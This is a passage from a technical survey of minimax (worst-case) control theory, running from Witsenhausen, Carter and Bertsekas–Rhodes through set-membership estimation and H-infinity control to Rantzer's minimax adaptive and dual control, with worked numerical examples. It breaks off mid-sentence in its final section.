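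Kjellqvist and Rantzer (2024), in *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control*, credit Witsenhausen's thesis with introducing minimax control as a decision-theoretic approach to uncertain dynamic systems. Rawlings and Mannini (2025), in *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*, trace the earlier study of worst-case disturbances to Bulgakov in the 1940s, followed in the early 1960s by Gadzhiev and Stikhin in the Soviet Union and then by Dorato and Drenick in the West. The thesis seems to have added the general formulation in terms of set-membership uncertainty and guaranteed performance.

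### Wind, heat and launch loads

An engineer has to finish a rocket's control system before anyone knows what the wind will be on launch day. Carter (1966), in *A Worst Disturbance Design Criterion in the Theory of Analytical Control Systems*, a NASA memorandum from the month after Witsenhausen's thesis, treated the wind as an opponent with a limited supply of energy. If $w(t)$ is the wind at time $t$, Carter allowed any wind that satisfies

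$$\int w(t)^2\,dt \le \rho^2.$$

Such a wind can be strong for a short time or weak for a long time, so the class includes gusts and breezes but excludes gales. Carter suggested calculating the integral for many recorded disturbances and setting $\rho^2$ to the largest value.

He solved the problem by subtracting $\lambda$ times the wind's energy from the cost. The imagined opponent maximises the result, and the engineer looks for the $\lambda$ at which the energy stays within the bound. For example, an object's position $x$ might change at the rate $u + w$, where $u$ is the control and $w$ is the wind, with a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ per unit of time. Without wind, the best control is $u=-x$. With $\lambda = 4$, Carter's equations give $u = -1.15x$ and a worst wind of $0.29x$, which pushes harder the further the object has drifted. As $\lambda$ grows, the worst wind approaches zero and the control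 returns to $-x$.

Carter warned that the worst wind might not resemble any wind on record, and that engineers should check whether it is reasonable. The same warning applies to set-membership models, because a set that contains every recorded disturbance usually also contains combinations that nobody has recorded, and one of those can determine the design.

Johnson (1967), in *A Study of Minimax Solutions for Saturn Control Problems*, used "minimax" in a different sense, to mean minimising the peak of some quantity during a flight, such as the load on a Saturn rocket at launch or the surface temperature of a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere. The peak matters because a vehicle can burn up even if its average temperature is low. This maximum is taken over time, and the model need not include any uncertainty. An engineer who wants to keep the temperature below a ceiling under every possible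 disturbance has to take the maximum over both time and disturbances, which leads to the target tubes described below.

### The backward recursion

Suppose a controller sees the state $x_k$ at step $k$ and picks a control $u_k$ from a set $U_k$. A disturbance $w_k$ then takes some value in a set $W_k$, and the next state is $f_k(x_k,u_k,w_k)$. Each step adds $g_k(x_k,u_k,w_k)$ to the total cost, and the final state adds $g_N(x_N)$. The task is to find the control law that minimizes the largest total cost the disturbances can cause.

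Comparing all the control laws is impractical even for a small problem. With ten states, three controls and five steps, there are $3^{50}$, or about $7\times10^{23}$. Dynamic programming needs only fifty small calculations, one for each state and step, working backward from the last step.

Let $V_k(x)$ be the lowest cost that the controller can guarantee from step $k$ onwards when the state is $x$. At the end there is nothing left to decide, so $V_N(x) = g_N(x)$. At any earlier step, the controller assumes that the disturbance will be the worst one for the chosen control, and that it will itself act as well as possible afterwards:

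$$V_k(x) = \min_{u\in U_k}\;\max_{w\in W_k}\;\big[\,g_k(x,u,w) + V_{k+1}(f_k(x,u,w))\,\big].$$

Replacing all later costs by $V_{k+1}$ is justified because the controller will see the next state before it acts again. It can therefore prepare a separate response for each state that the disturbance might lead to. This means one set of later rules can be the best for all of those states at once, so the later decisions can be optimised first.

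The recursion for expected cost has the same form.

| | Expected cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the disturbance | probabilities $p_k(w)$ | a set $W_k$ |
| Final step | $V_N(x)=g_N(x)$ | $V_N(x)=g_N(x)$ |
| Earlier steps | $V_k(x)=\min_u \sum_w p_k(w)\,[g_k+V_{k+1}]$ | $V_k(x)=\min_u \max_{w\in W_k}[g_k+V_{k+1}]$ |
| Meaning of $V_k(x)$ | lowest expected remaining cost | lowest guaranteed remaining cost |
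| Assumption about earlier disturbances | they do not affect the probabilities | they do not affect the set |

The method works in both columns because averages and maxima share two properties. If some of the remaining costs rise and none fall, neither the average nor the maximum falls. If every remaining cost rises by the same amount, both rise by that amount. Kjellqvist and Rantzer use the same two properties to study problems with more and more steps. In their problem, the guaranteed cost never falls as the number of steps grows, so it either approaches a limit or increases without bound.

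The last row of the table excludes Carter's wind, because a strong gust now leaves less energy for later. Suppose the state starts at 0, each step adds the control and the disturbance to it, and the cost is the distance from 0 after the first step plus the distance after the second. If each disturbance can be as large as 1, the lowest guaranteed cost is 2. If instead the squares of the two disturbances can add up to at most 1, the lowest guaranteed cost is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The recursion still works in the second case if the state includes the remaining energy. Rawlings and Mannini call a limit on each disturbance a stage bound and a limit on the total energy a signal bound. For linear systems with quadratic costs, their solution uses a single multiplier like Carter's $\lambda$ for a signal bound and a separate multiplier at every step for a stage bound. Two papers from January 2026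 treat the cases separately: *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (2026) covers signal bounds, and *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* (2026) covers stage bounds.

### Why feedback lowers the guarantee

The controller in the recursion sees each new state before it acts. To see how much this helps, suppose the state starts at 0 and each of two steps adds a control of any size and a disturbance of $+1$ or $-1$. The loss is the final distance from 0.

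With feedback, the controller sees $x_1$ and can choose $u_1 = -x_1$, which cancels everything that has happened so far. Only the last disturbance remains, so the final distance is 1. In terms of the recursion,

$$V_2(x)=|x|,\qquad V_1(x)=\min_u\max_{w=\pm1}|x+u+w| = \min_u\big(|x+u|+1\big)=1,\qquad V_0(0)=1.$$

Without feedback, the controller must choose both controls in advance, and only their sum $c$ matters. The disturbances add up to $-2$, 0 or 2, so the largest final distance is $|c|+2$. The best plan has $c=0$ and guarantees a final distance of at most 2. Over $N$ steps, the best plan guarantees at most $N$, while feedback still guarantees at most 1.

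Feedback may have no advantage in the same problem if the criterion is expected cost. If the two disturbances are independent tosses of a fair coin, the fixed plan ends at distance 2 half the time and at 0 otherwise, an average of 1. Feedback always ends at distance 1, so the averages are equal. An engineer who minimises expected distance would have no reason to pay for a sensor. If the cost is the square of the distance, however, feedback also has the lower expected cost, 1 compared with 2.

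Feedback helps less when the control is weak. If $|u|$ is at most 0.5, the controller can cancel only half of a disturbance of 1, and the guarantee rises from 1 to 1.5.

This limited version also shows a weakness in ranking control laws by guaranteed performance alone. Suppose the disturbance can take any value between $-1$ and $1$, and the first one is 0. A controller that then needlessly applies $u_1=0.5$ ends at a distance of at most 1.5, so its guarantee is as good as before, but $u_1=0$ would have reduced the maximum distance to 1. The two laws have the same guaranteed performance. The recursion selects the second because it minimises the worst remaining cost at every state, including states that the worst disturbances never reach. An engineer who finds a minimax law by another method should therefore check that it also minimises the worst remaining cost after milder disturbances.

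### The 1968 paper on sampled systems

By 1968 Witsenhausen was at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In his paper of that year, a bounded control and a bounded disturbance act continuously on a linear system, but the controller receives the state only at a finite number of fixed times and has to follow a plan between them. Only the state at the end of a preset period affects the cost, and the cost function has to be either convex or concave.

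The simplest such system is a point that moves along a line at the rate $u+w$, where neither $u$ nor $w$ can exceed 1 in size. The point starts at 0, and the cost is its final distance from 0. If the controller measures the position at $N$ equally spaced times, beginning at time 0 and ending one interval before the final time $T$, it can use each interval to cancel the drift from the previous one. Only the drift from the last interval remains, so the controller can guarantee a final distance of at most $T/N$. With $T=2$, this bound is 2 for one measurement and 1 for two, as in the example above.

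With several state variables, the recursion requires $V_k$ at every point of a space with many dimensions. Witsenhausen's alternative was a dual algorithm, based on Werner Fenchel's theory of convex functions, which works with the *support functions* of reachable sets. The support function of a set $S$ gives the furthest extent of the set in each direction $q$:

$$\sigma_S(q)=\max_{x\in S}\; q\cdot x .$$

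Support functions are useful because those of successive displacements can be added. If a disturbance can move the state anywhere within a square and then anywhere within a disc, the reachable set is a square with rounded corners, which is awkward to describe by equations. Its support function is the sum of those for the square and the disc. For a linear system, the displacement over a sampling interval is a sum of many small displacements, so adding the support functions of the sets of possible small displacements describes the whole reachable set.

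In a minimax calculation, one can replace a convex cost $h(x)$ with its conjugate $h^*(q)=\max_x[q\cdot x-h(x)]$, which describes $h$ by the straight lines, or planes, that touch its graph from below. If the next state is $x+u+w$, each backward step consists of three operations on the conjugate of $V_{k+1}$.

1. Subtract $\sigma_W(q)$, to account for the disturbance.
2. If the result is not convex, replace it with the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds it.
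3. Add $\sigma_U(-q)$, to account for the control.

In the two-step example, the conjugate of $|x|$ is 0 for $q$ between $-1$ and 1, and infinite elsewhere. Subtracting $\sigma_W(q)=|q|$ leaves $-|q|$ on that interval, which peaks at 0, and the second operation flattens it to $-1$. Allowing a control of any size makes the function infinite except at $q=0$, where it is still $-1$. Converting back gives $V_1(x)=1$, as before. Leaving out the second operation would give 0, which is the cost for a controller that knows the coming disturbance.

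Witsenhausen also warned that a discrete minimax principle is generally incorrect for problems of this class. In ordinary optimal control, Pontryagin's maximum principle provides a local test, which checks at each moment along a single path whether changing the control would reduce the cost. A similar test along the worst path can reject the minimax control. In the last step of the example, starting from $x=0$, the minimax control is $u=0$, and the two worst disturbances are $+1$ and $-1$. If the disturbance is $+1$, the state ends at 1, and a slightly negative $u$ would have brought it closer to 0, so $u=0$ fails the test. But a negative $u$ raises the cost when the disturbance is $-1$, which raises the worst-case cost.

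Witsenhausen stated this generally in a passage of his 1968 paper that Rawlings and Mannini quote: "a global minimax need not be a local minimax." Rawlings and Mannini think that engineers paid too little attention to this warning for decades, and that many methods based on such local conditions failed because of the problem. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan rediscovered the problem in 2020 while researching minimax optimisation for machine learning.

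Witsenhausen is also known for a separate counterexample from 1968. It concerns a linear system in which a later controller does not have all the information an earlier one had. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, explains that the controllers with the lowest expected quadratic cost may then be nonlinear. He shows that linear controllers are optimal for the same system if the criterion is an induced norm, a worst-case measure.

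### Target sets and target tubes

Some requirements are either met or not, such as keeping a spacecraft within its safe corridor during re-entry or a chemical process within its permitted range. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) asked from which states a controller can guarantee that the final state will lie in a given target set. This is a minimax problem with a penalty of 0 if the final state is inside the target set and 1 if it is outside. They credited Witsenhausen's thesis and 1968 paper with treating parts of this problem within a more general one.

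Their solution also works backwards. Let the next state be $f(x,u)+w$, and let $T_N$ be the target. Each step back requires two sets:

$$E_{k+1}=\{z:\ z+w\in T_{k+1}\ \text{for every } w\in W\},$$
$$T_k=\{x:\ f(x,u)\in E_{k+1}\ \text{for some } u\in U\}.$$

The set $E_{k+1}$ is the target shrunk by a safety margin, so that no disturbance can carry a state in $E_{k+1}$ out of the target. The set $T_k$ contains every state from which some control reaches $E_{k+1}$. From a state in $T_k$, the controller can guarantee that the state ends in the target. From any other state, whatever the controller does, some disturbance at each step keeps the state outside the next set, and so outside the target at the end.

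Let the next state be $x+u+w$ and the target be $[-1,1]$. If the control can be at most 1 in size and the disturbance at most 0.5, then $E_N$ is $[-0.5,0.5]$ and $T_{N-1}$ is $[-1.5,1.5]$. The safe set widens by 0.5 on each side with every step back. If the control can be at most 0.5 and the disturbance can be as large as 0.9, $E_N$ is only $[-0.1,0.1]$ and $T_{N-1}$ is $[-0.6,0.6]$. At the next step back, no starting point can keep the state within 0.6 of the centre under a disturbance of 0.9 in either direction.

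| Steps before the end | Control up to 1, disturbance up to 0.5 | Control up to 0.5, disturbance up to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $[-1,1]$ | $[-1,1]$ |
| 1 | $[-1.5,1.5]$ | $[-0.6,0.6]$ |
| 2 | $[-2,2]$ | empty |
| 3 | $[-2.5,2.5]$ | empty |

In general, if the control is limited to $a$ and the disturbance to $b$, a safe interval of half-width $r$ becomes one of half-width $r-b+a$, provided that $r$ is at least $b$. If the target were $[-0.4,0.4]$ and the disturbance could be 0.5, even an unlimited control could not guarantee success, because the last disturbance comes after the last control.

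An empty set means that no guarantee exists, but the controller may still be unlikely to fail. In the right-hand column, suppose the state is 0 two steps before the end and the disturbances are independent and equally likely to take any value between $-0.9$ and 0.9. A controller that always steers towards 0 misses the target only if the first disturbance is larger than 0.6 in size and the second is large enough in the same direction. This happens about once in 36 attempts. An engineer who knew the probabilities might accept that risk, but the minimax criterion ranks this controller no higher than one that does not steer at all.

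A *target tube* assigns a target set to each step. To keep the state inside the tube, Bertsekas and Rhodes remove from each safe set the states that lie outside the tube at that step, then continue backwards. With the numbers in the left-hand column and a tube that is $[-1,1]$ at every step, each safe set is the full interval $[-1,1]$, so a state that starts inside can stay there indefinitely. Bertsekas pointed out in *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (2015) that these algorithms are essentially special cases of value iteration, the repeated application of the backward recursion. In model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly replans as it moves forward, engineers call the set of safe starting states the robust controllable set, according to *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018).

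Calculating the sets becomes harder as the number of state variables grows. Bertsekas and Rhodes showed that for linear systems whose given sets are polyhedra, the safe sets are also polyhedra, and support functions help to find their faces. The number of faces tends to increase with each step back, so they proposed fitting an ellipsoid inside each set. This yields a simple linear control law, but the ellipsoids leave out some safe states, so the method can fail even when a guarantee exists. The linear law can also have a dead zone, in which the controller does nothing as long as the state would land in the reduced target without control. They extended the method to control from noisy measurements, but their conditions for that case are sufficient but not necessary.

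### The order of moves

In the recursion, the minimum is to the left of the maximum, so the controller chooses first and the disturbance may be the worst one for that control. Reversing the order would let the controller see the disturbance before acting. The reversed value can never be higher, and it is often easier to calculate, since it requires solving only an ordinary optimal control problem for each disturbance. If the two values differ, though, the controller cannot guarantee the reversed value.

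Schmitendorf (1976), in *Minmax Control of Systems with Uncertainty in the Initial State*, gave an example in which the order matters for some states and not for others. A point moves along a line for one unit of time at a speed $u$ that the controller sets. The measured starting position is $x$, but the true one is $x+q$, with an error $q$ between $-1$ and 1. At constant speed the cost is

$$J=\tfrac12(x+q+u)^2+\tfrac12u^2 .$$

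If the error $q$ were known, the best control would be $-(x+q)/2$ and the cost $(x+q)^2/4$. For a measured position of 1 or more, the worst error is $q=1$, and planning for it gives the minimax control, $-(x+1)/2$. Between $-1$ and 1, planning for a single error does not work, so the minimax control is $u=-x$, which makes errors of $+1$ and $-1$ equally costly.

| Measured position | Minimax control | Lowest guaranteed cost | Worst cost if $q$ were known in advance |
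|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | $-0.5$ | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | $-1$ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | $-2$ | 4 | 4 |

An engineer who planned for $q=1$ at a measured position of 0 would choose $u=-0.5$. If the error turned out to be $-1$, the cost would be 1.25, more than double the lowest achievable worst-case cost of 0.5.

In the last two rows the problem has a *saddle point*, a control and an error such that changing the control alone cannot lower the cost and changing the error alone cannot raise it. A saddle point must exist if the sets of controls and disturbances are convex, closed and bounded, and the cost is convex in the control and concave in the disturbance. Here the cost is convex in the error, so the worst error is always at one end of its range, and a small change in the control can make it jump to the other end. Carter avoided this difficulty because his penalty made the cost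 concave in the wind. His continuous-time equations also have separate terms for the control and the wind, which are added at each moment, so the minimum and maximum can be taken in either order. In discrete time the control and the disturbance interact in the next state, and Rawlings and Mannini find that the penalty must be high enough to outweigh the disturbance's effect on later costs.

Without a saddle point, the minimax control guards against several errors at once. Blum (1971), in *Min-max feedback control of uncertain systems*, proved that the minimum and maximum can change places if the uncertain parameter follows a *mixed strategy*, meaning that its value is chosen at random from several. In Schmitendorf's example, if the measured position $x$ is between $-1$ and $1$ and the error is $+1$ with probability $(1+x)/2$ and $-1$ otherwise, the average error is $x$. The control with the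 lowest expected cost is then $-(x+x)/2=-x$, which is the minimax control. These are the least favourable probabilities, as in Wald's game against nature.

Schmitendorf found such weights by guessing how many errors to include and which ones, and he knew of no systematic way to choose. In a problem with two state variables, he tried one pair of the four extreme errors and it worked, but other pairs would have failed. The benefit of minimax control can also be small. For a measured state far from the target, a control that ignored the measurement error had a worst cost of 184.55, compared with a minimax cost of 183.59.

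Randomising does not help the controller if the disturbance can depend on the control actually applied, as the recursion assumes. It also does not help if the cost is convex in the control and the permitted controls form a convex set, because the average of the controls would do at least as well. Randomising can help when neither condition holds. For example, suppose that a thruster can fire only left or right, $u=\pm1$, the disturbance is also $\pm1$, and the cost is $|u+w|$. Either fixed choice has a worst-case cost of 2. If the controller tosses a coin and the disturbance does not depend on the result, the expected cost is 1. The actual cost can still be 2, however, so this may be no improvement for someone who adopted the minimax criterion to rule out a disaster.

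In a pursuit-evasion game, sometimes neither player can guarantee a win. Suppose an evader and a pursuer can each change the separation between them by up to 1, and the evader escapes if the final separation is at least 0.5. If the initial separation is at least 0.5, the evader can escape even when moving first. If it is smaller, whoever moves second can win, so neither player has a guarantee when moving first. Bertsekas and Rhodes divided such games into regions where escape is guaranteed, capture is guaranteed, or neither is, and left the study of mixed strategies in the third region to others.

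### Worst-case control in ordinary conditions

The control law in Schmitendorf's example also solves a one-step version of the problem that Rawlings and Mannini study, where a disturbance of at most 1 replaces the measurement error. For states between $-1$ and 1, the controller cancels the whole deviation. For states above 1, it applies $-(x+1)/2$. A standard regulator that ignores disturbances applies $-x/2$ everywhere. The worst-case control is twice as strong as the standard one at $x=1$, but only 10 per cent stronger at $x=10$. Worst-case design changes the control most when the disturbance is large compared with the state.

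Rawlings and Mannini compared the two kinds of regulator in simulations of a car suspension and a chemical reactor, with many different settings. The disturbances were bumps, ramps, steps and similar patterns, not chosen to be the worst possible. The worst-case regulator performed better in 29.9 per cent of cases for the suspension and 30.1 per cent for the reactor. These results are no evidence against its guarantee, because the tests mostly left out the disturbances it was designed for. They do suggest that an engineer who adopts the minimax criterion should expect somewhat worse results under most ordinary disturbances.

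## Worst-case control when the state or the parameters are unknown

The recursion in Witsenhausen's minimax control assumes that the controller receives the exact state before every decision. Real sensors are noisy, and some important quantities, such as the weight of ice on a wing, may have no sensor. The controller then has only its record of past measurements and controls, which grows with every step. Designers therefore look for a summary that is small enough to store but keeps all the information needed for worst-case decisions.

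### The set of possible states

If the uncertain quantities have bounds but no probabilities, the obvious summary is the set of states that are consistent with the record. Updating it takes two operations. Prediction applies the latest control and every allowed disturbance to every state in the set. Intersection then removes the states that could not have produced the new measurement. If the next state is $f(x,u,w)$ and the sensor shows $y=h(x)+v$, with an error $v$ from a set $V$, the new set is

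$$S_{k+1}=\{f(x,u_k,w):\ x\in S_k,\ w\in W\}\ \cap\ \{x:\ y_{k+1}-h(x)\in V\}.$$

For example, an object on a line moves from $x$ to $x+u+w$, and neither the disturbance $w$ nor the position sensor's error can exceed 1 in size.

| Operation | Possible positions |
|---|---|
| Start | $[-2,\,2]$ |
| The sensor shows 1.5 | $[0.5,\,2]$ |
| The controller applies $u=-1$ | $[-1.5,\,2]$ |
| The sensor shows $-1.2$ | $[-1.5,\,-0.2]$ |

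If one step remains and the cost is the final distance from 0, the controller should steer the middle of the interval to 0 by choosing $u=0.85$. The guaranteed cost is 1.65, which is half the width of the interval plus the last disturbance.

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *Recursive state estimation for a set-membership description of uncertainty*, studied how to update the set of possible states of a linear system. They considered two cases, one with a limit on the total energy of the disturbances and errors and one with a separate limit on each. Under an energy limit, the set is an ellipsoid, which a centre and a matrix describe completely. Under separate limits, the set can gain faces at every step, so engineers often replace it with a simpler shape that contains it. The guarantee still holds because the simpler shape includes every possible state, but the controller becomes more cautious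 than necessary.

The probabilistic counterpart is the *belief state*, the probability distribution of the present state given the record. In the standard linear model with normally distributed noise, a measurement narrows this distribution by the same amount whatever its value, whereas the width of a consistent set depends on the value measured. If the second measurement above had been 0.25, the interval would have been 2 wide instead of 1.3. A measurement of 4 would have left no possible position, which would prove that one of the assumed bounds was wrong. A normal distribution can never provide such a proof because it rules nothing out. However, a consistent set contains no information about which of its positions are more plausible, so a position that requires the largest allowed error in every measurement counts as much as one that requires no error.

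### Sufficiently informative functions

In 1973, Bertsekas and Rhodes introduced the *sufficiently informative function*, a summary that can replace the whole record without raising the lowest cost the controller can guarantee. It parallels the sufficient statistic of probabilistic control. They also identified conditions under which the optimal controller splits into an estimator, which computes the summary, and an actuator, which turns the summary into a control. The split simplifies the calculation only for a limited class of problems, partly because the recursion must assign a value to every possible set of states. A system with ten states has 1,023 non-empty sets.

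*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) gives two conditions that a summary must meet when the cost of a strategy is its largest cost at any single step.

1. For each action, the summary gives the same worst present cost as the full record.
2. For each action, it gives the same set of possible next summaries as the full record.

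If the controller observes the current state exactly, the state itself meets both conditions. If observations are delayed, the controller needs the last observed state and the controls applied since that state occurred. If observations are noisy, the set of states consistent with them is enough.

That set may not be enough if costs add up over time. Suppose a controller cannot tell whether the present state is L or R and has not observed its costs so far.

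| Present state | Cost so far | Further cost of action 1 | Further cost of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The minimax choice is action 2, because its worst total cost is 5, against 8 for action 1. Action 1 is better only if past costs are left out, since its maximum further cost is 3, against 4 for action 2. A worst-case controller therefore has to keep track of the largest past cost compatible with each possible present state. A controller that minimises expected cost could ignore past costs, because their average is the same whichever action it takes.

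Control theorists call this function the *cost-to-come*. Didinsky (1995), in *Design of minimax controllers for nonlinear systems using cost-to-come methods*, used it to convert problems with partial measurements into problems with full information, which dynamic programming can solve. But a function of the state usually has infinitely many dimensions, which makes the converted problem difficult. Didinsky identified two classes of problem that avoid this difficulty. In one, the controller can act as if the state had a particular worst-case value, and in the other, a finite number of parameters describes the function. Baras and Patel (1998), in *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, also separated estimation from control, for nonlinear systems with persistent bounded noise.

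When an exact summary is too large, a controller can use an approximate one. Dave and colleagues allow the worst present cost computed from the summary to be wrong by up to $\epsilon_t$, and the predicted set of next summaries to differ from the true set by up to $\delta_t$ in Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between a point in either set and the nearest point in the other. If small changes in the summary also have limited effects on how it evolves, the approximation adds only a bounded amount to the worst-case cost. The conditions involve only observations, actions and costs, so a program can learn a summary from data without a model of the system. However, both errors must stay within their limits for every possible record, which finite data alone cannot confirm.

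### H-infinity control

A designer who uses bounded sets has to state in advance how large a disturbance can be. H-infinity control, named after a mathematical measure of a system's gain, replaces the bound with a price. For the linear system $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, the objective is

$$\inf_{\mu}\ \sup_{w,\,N}\ \sum_{t=0}^{N}\Big(|x_t|_Q^2+|u_t|_R^2-\gamma^2|w_t|^2\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the control law, $N$ is the last step, and $|x|_Q^2$ means $x^\top Qx$, a weighted sum of squares and products. The problem is a game in which an imagined opponent picks the disturbances and pays $\gamma^2$ for each unit of their energy. Carter used a price of this kind to enforce a known energy limit. In H-infinity control, the designer usually looks for the smallest $\gamma$ at which the value of the game is finite. If the system then starts at rest, the total cost is at most $\gamma^2$ times the energy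 of the disturbances, whatever they are.

For the system $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$ with a cost of $x^2+u^2$ per step, a regulator that ignores disturbances applies $-0.62x$. If the ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance must stay within $\gamma^2=4$, the control is $-0.76x$, and it approaches $-x$ as $\gamma^2$ falls towards 2. The control $-x$ cancels each disturbance $w$ one step after it arrives, which adds $w^2$ to the cost for the displacement and $w^2$ for the correction. No control law can guarantee a ratio below 2.

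This guarantee also covers some errors in the model. Neglected dynamics act on the system like a disturbance, and by the small-gain theorem the system remains stable if their own gain is below $1/\gamma$. The weakness of the guarantee is that it limits only a total, so it can permit one large deviation in exchange for many small ones. (H-infinity control is also a limiting case of risk-sensitive control, one of the criteria between the average and the worst case.)

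### Which way does the control push?

An unknown parameter can be treated as a part of the state that never changes. The summary is then a set of pairs, each containing a possible state and a possible parameter value. The controller's actions may determine how quickly this set shrinks. Kjellqvist and Rantzer trace this point to Feldbaum, whose theory of *dual control* dates from the early 1960s and who observed that optimal controllers for uncertain systems tend to both regulate and experiment.

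Suppose the next state is $x+bu+w$, where $b$ is either 1 or $-1$ and $|w|$ is at most 1. The controller sees $x$ but does not know $b$, as might happen with a motor whose wires may be swapped. No fixed rule $u=-kx$ keeps the state bounded for both values of $b$. The rule multiplies the state by $1-k$ if $b=1$ and by $1+k$ if $b=-1$. At least one of these factors has absolute value 1 or more, and for that value of $b$ the disturbances $w$ can make the state grow without limit.

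After a positive control $u$, the displacement is between $u-1$ and $u+1$ if $b=1$, and between $-u-1$ and $-u+1$ if $b=-1$. These ranges do not overlap if $u > 1$, so the displacement always reveals $b$. If $u \le 1$, any displacement of size at most $1-u$ is consistent with both values of $b$, and an opponent who picks the disturbance can always produce such a displacement. If the disturbance is instead uniformly distributed over its range, a control of $u=0.5$ fails to reveal $b$ half the time.

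Probing is risky because a control in the wrong direction pushes the state away from its target. Suppose the goal is to minimize the greatest distance from 0 that the state reaches after the present decision, and let $s$ be the present distance. With one step left, there is no later decision in which to use new information, so the best control is $u=0$, which guarantees a distance of at most $s+1$.

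With two steps left, a controller that never probes can guarantee only $s+2$. A probe slightly larger than 1 reveals $b$ but may immediately carry the state slightly beyond $s+2$. A probe of 0.5 is better than either because it guarantees $s+1.5$. If it doesn't reveal $b$, the displacement is at most 0.5 and the last step adds at most 1. If it does reveal $b$, the displacement is at most 1.5 and the controller can then bring the state back.

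Longer horizons follow the same pattern. If the guarantee with $n$ steps left is $s+c_n$, then $c_1=1$, the best probe with $n$ steps left is $c_{n-1}/2$, and $c_n=1+c_{n-1}/2$.

| Steps left | Guarantee without probing | Best first probe | Guarantee with the best probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s+1$ | 0 | $s+1$ |
| 2 | $s+2$ | 0.5 | $s+1.5$ |
| 3 | $s+3$ | 0.75 | $s+1.75$ |
| 4 | $s+4$ | 0.875 | $s+1.875$ |
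| Many | grows without limit | close to 1 | close to $s+2$ |

The best probe grows with the horizon because the controller has more time to use what it learns. The probe never exceeds 1, so even the optimal controller accepts some chance of learning nothing. If any probe large enough to be useful could destroy the system, the controller cannot make this trade-off, and a learning agent may have to defer to a mentor who already knows what is safe.

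### Adapting to a list of possible models

In *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (2020), Anders Rantzer of Lund University combined unknown parameters with the H-infinity objective. He assumes that the controller observes the whole state and that the matrices $A$ and $B$ are constant but unknown. The opponent now picks the model as well as the disturbances.

Once the controller has seen the next state, each candidate model implies a particular disturbance. The total energy that model $i$ needs to explain the record is

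$$e_i=\sum_{\tau}\big|x_{\tau+1}-A_ix_\tau-B_iu_\tau\big|^2 .$$

For a finite list of models, the present state and these totals tell the controller everything it needs. Rantzer reformulated the game so that the opponent picks the next state $v$ directly and pays at the end for whichever model explains the record most cheaply. With no steps left, the value is $V_0(x,e)=-\gamma^2\min_i e_i$, and each earlier step adds

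$$V_{k+1}(x,e)=\min_u\max_v\Big[\,|x|_Q^2+|u|_R^2+V_k(v,e')\Big],\qquad e'_i=e_i+|v-A_ix-B_iu|^2 .$$

A finite guarantee exists if these values, for a record that is empty at the start, stay bounded as the number of steps grows.

The motor example shows how Rantzer's formulation differs from set membership. Suppose a probe of 0.5 produces a displacement of 0.4. If $b=1$, the disturbance was $-0.1$, and if $b=-1$, it was 0.9. Both are within the bound of 1, so a set-membership controller cannot rule out either value of $b$. In Rantzer's formulation, the two disturbances have energies of 0.01 and 0.81, so $b=1$ fits the data better, but later data can reverse this.

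The recursion is usually too hard to solve exactly. Rantzer therefore proposed a simpler controller that has one H-infinity control law for each model and always applies the law for the model with the lowest $e_i$. If certain matrix inequalities have a solution for a given $\gamma$, the gain of the whole system, including the learning, is at most $\gamma$. The actual gain may be lower, and the suggested method of solving the inequalities may miss the smallest $\gamma$ for which they have a solution.

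One of his examples is a double integrator, which behaves like a cart pushed along a track, where the sign of the force is unknown. No linear feedback can stabilise it for both signs, but the adaptive controller has a bound of $\gamma=19$. In a simulation without disturbances, the controller found the sign by being unusually active at first. In another, with random noise and a reversal of the sign at step 10, it took longer to adapt after the reversal than at the start because the old data still supported the old sign.

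The worst disturbance for this controller grows exponentially. It keeps the present state large compared with everything in the record, so the controller can never estimate the sign reliably. The bound still holds because the disturbance's energy grows too. But this disturbance, like Carter's worst wind, may not be realistic.

Exact solutions exist for some special cases. Rantzer's *Minimax Adaptive Control for State Matrix with Unknown Sign* gives the optimal control law when only the sign of $A$ is unknown. His *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) solves the game for systems in which the control can move every state variable directly, with bounds on the parameters rather than a finite list. The optimal controller for these systems trades off exploration against exploitation. His *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) extends the exact approach to systems with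 a single input.

Kjellqvist and Rantzer removed the assumption that the controller has access to the state. For each model, their controller runs an *observer*, which estimates the state from noisy measurements assuming that the model is correct. They proved that, for a finite list of linear models, the observers' estimates and one running score per model are a sufficient summary. This avoids the infinite-dimensional summary that Didinsky found in the general case. For a practical controller, they choose the model with the best score every $\tau$ steps and use its control law until the next choice, so that the effects of the control have time to appear.

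The interval $\tau$ matters when information arrives late. In one example, an integrator has a delayed input of unknown sign. If a control reveals the sign after one step, $\tau=1$ is enough and the bound is $\gamma=6$. If the control reveals it after two steps, no solution was found with $\tau=1$, and the bound with $\tau=2$ is $\gamma=11.2$.

A harder example has two models that respond almost identically at first but differ in the long run. The guaranteed bound on the gain was $\gamma=20$, although the gain observed in a simulation with random noise stayed below 0.9. A conventional self-tuning controller had a lower observed gain at first, but its output spiked at step 355, while the minimax controller's did not. Kjellqvist and Rantzer point out that an awkward model on the list can severely weaken the guarantee even if the real system is easy to control. They also have no rule for choosing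 a finite list to represent a continuous range of models, or for measuring the resulting error.

### An exact answer for one unknown number

A preprint from August 2026 treats a continuous range of models, but for a much simpler system. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies a single state variable that starts at 0 and follows

$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 1,$$

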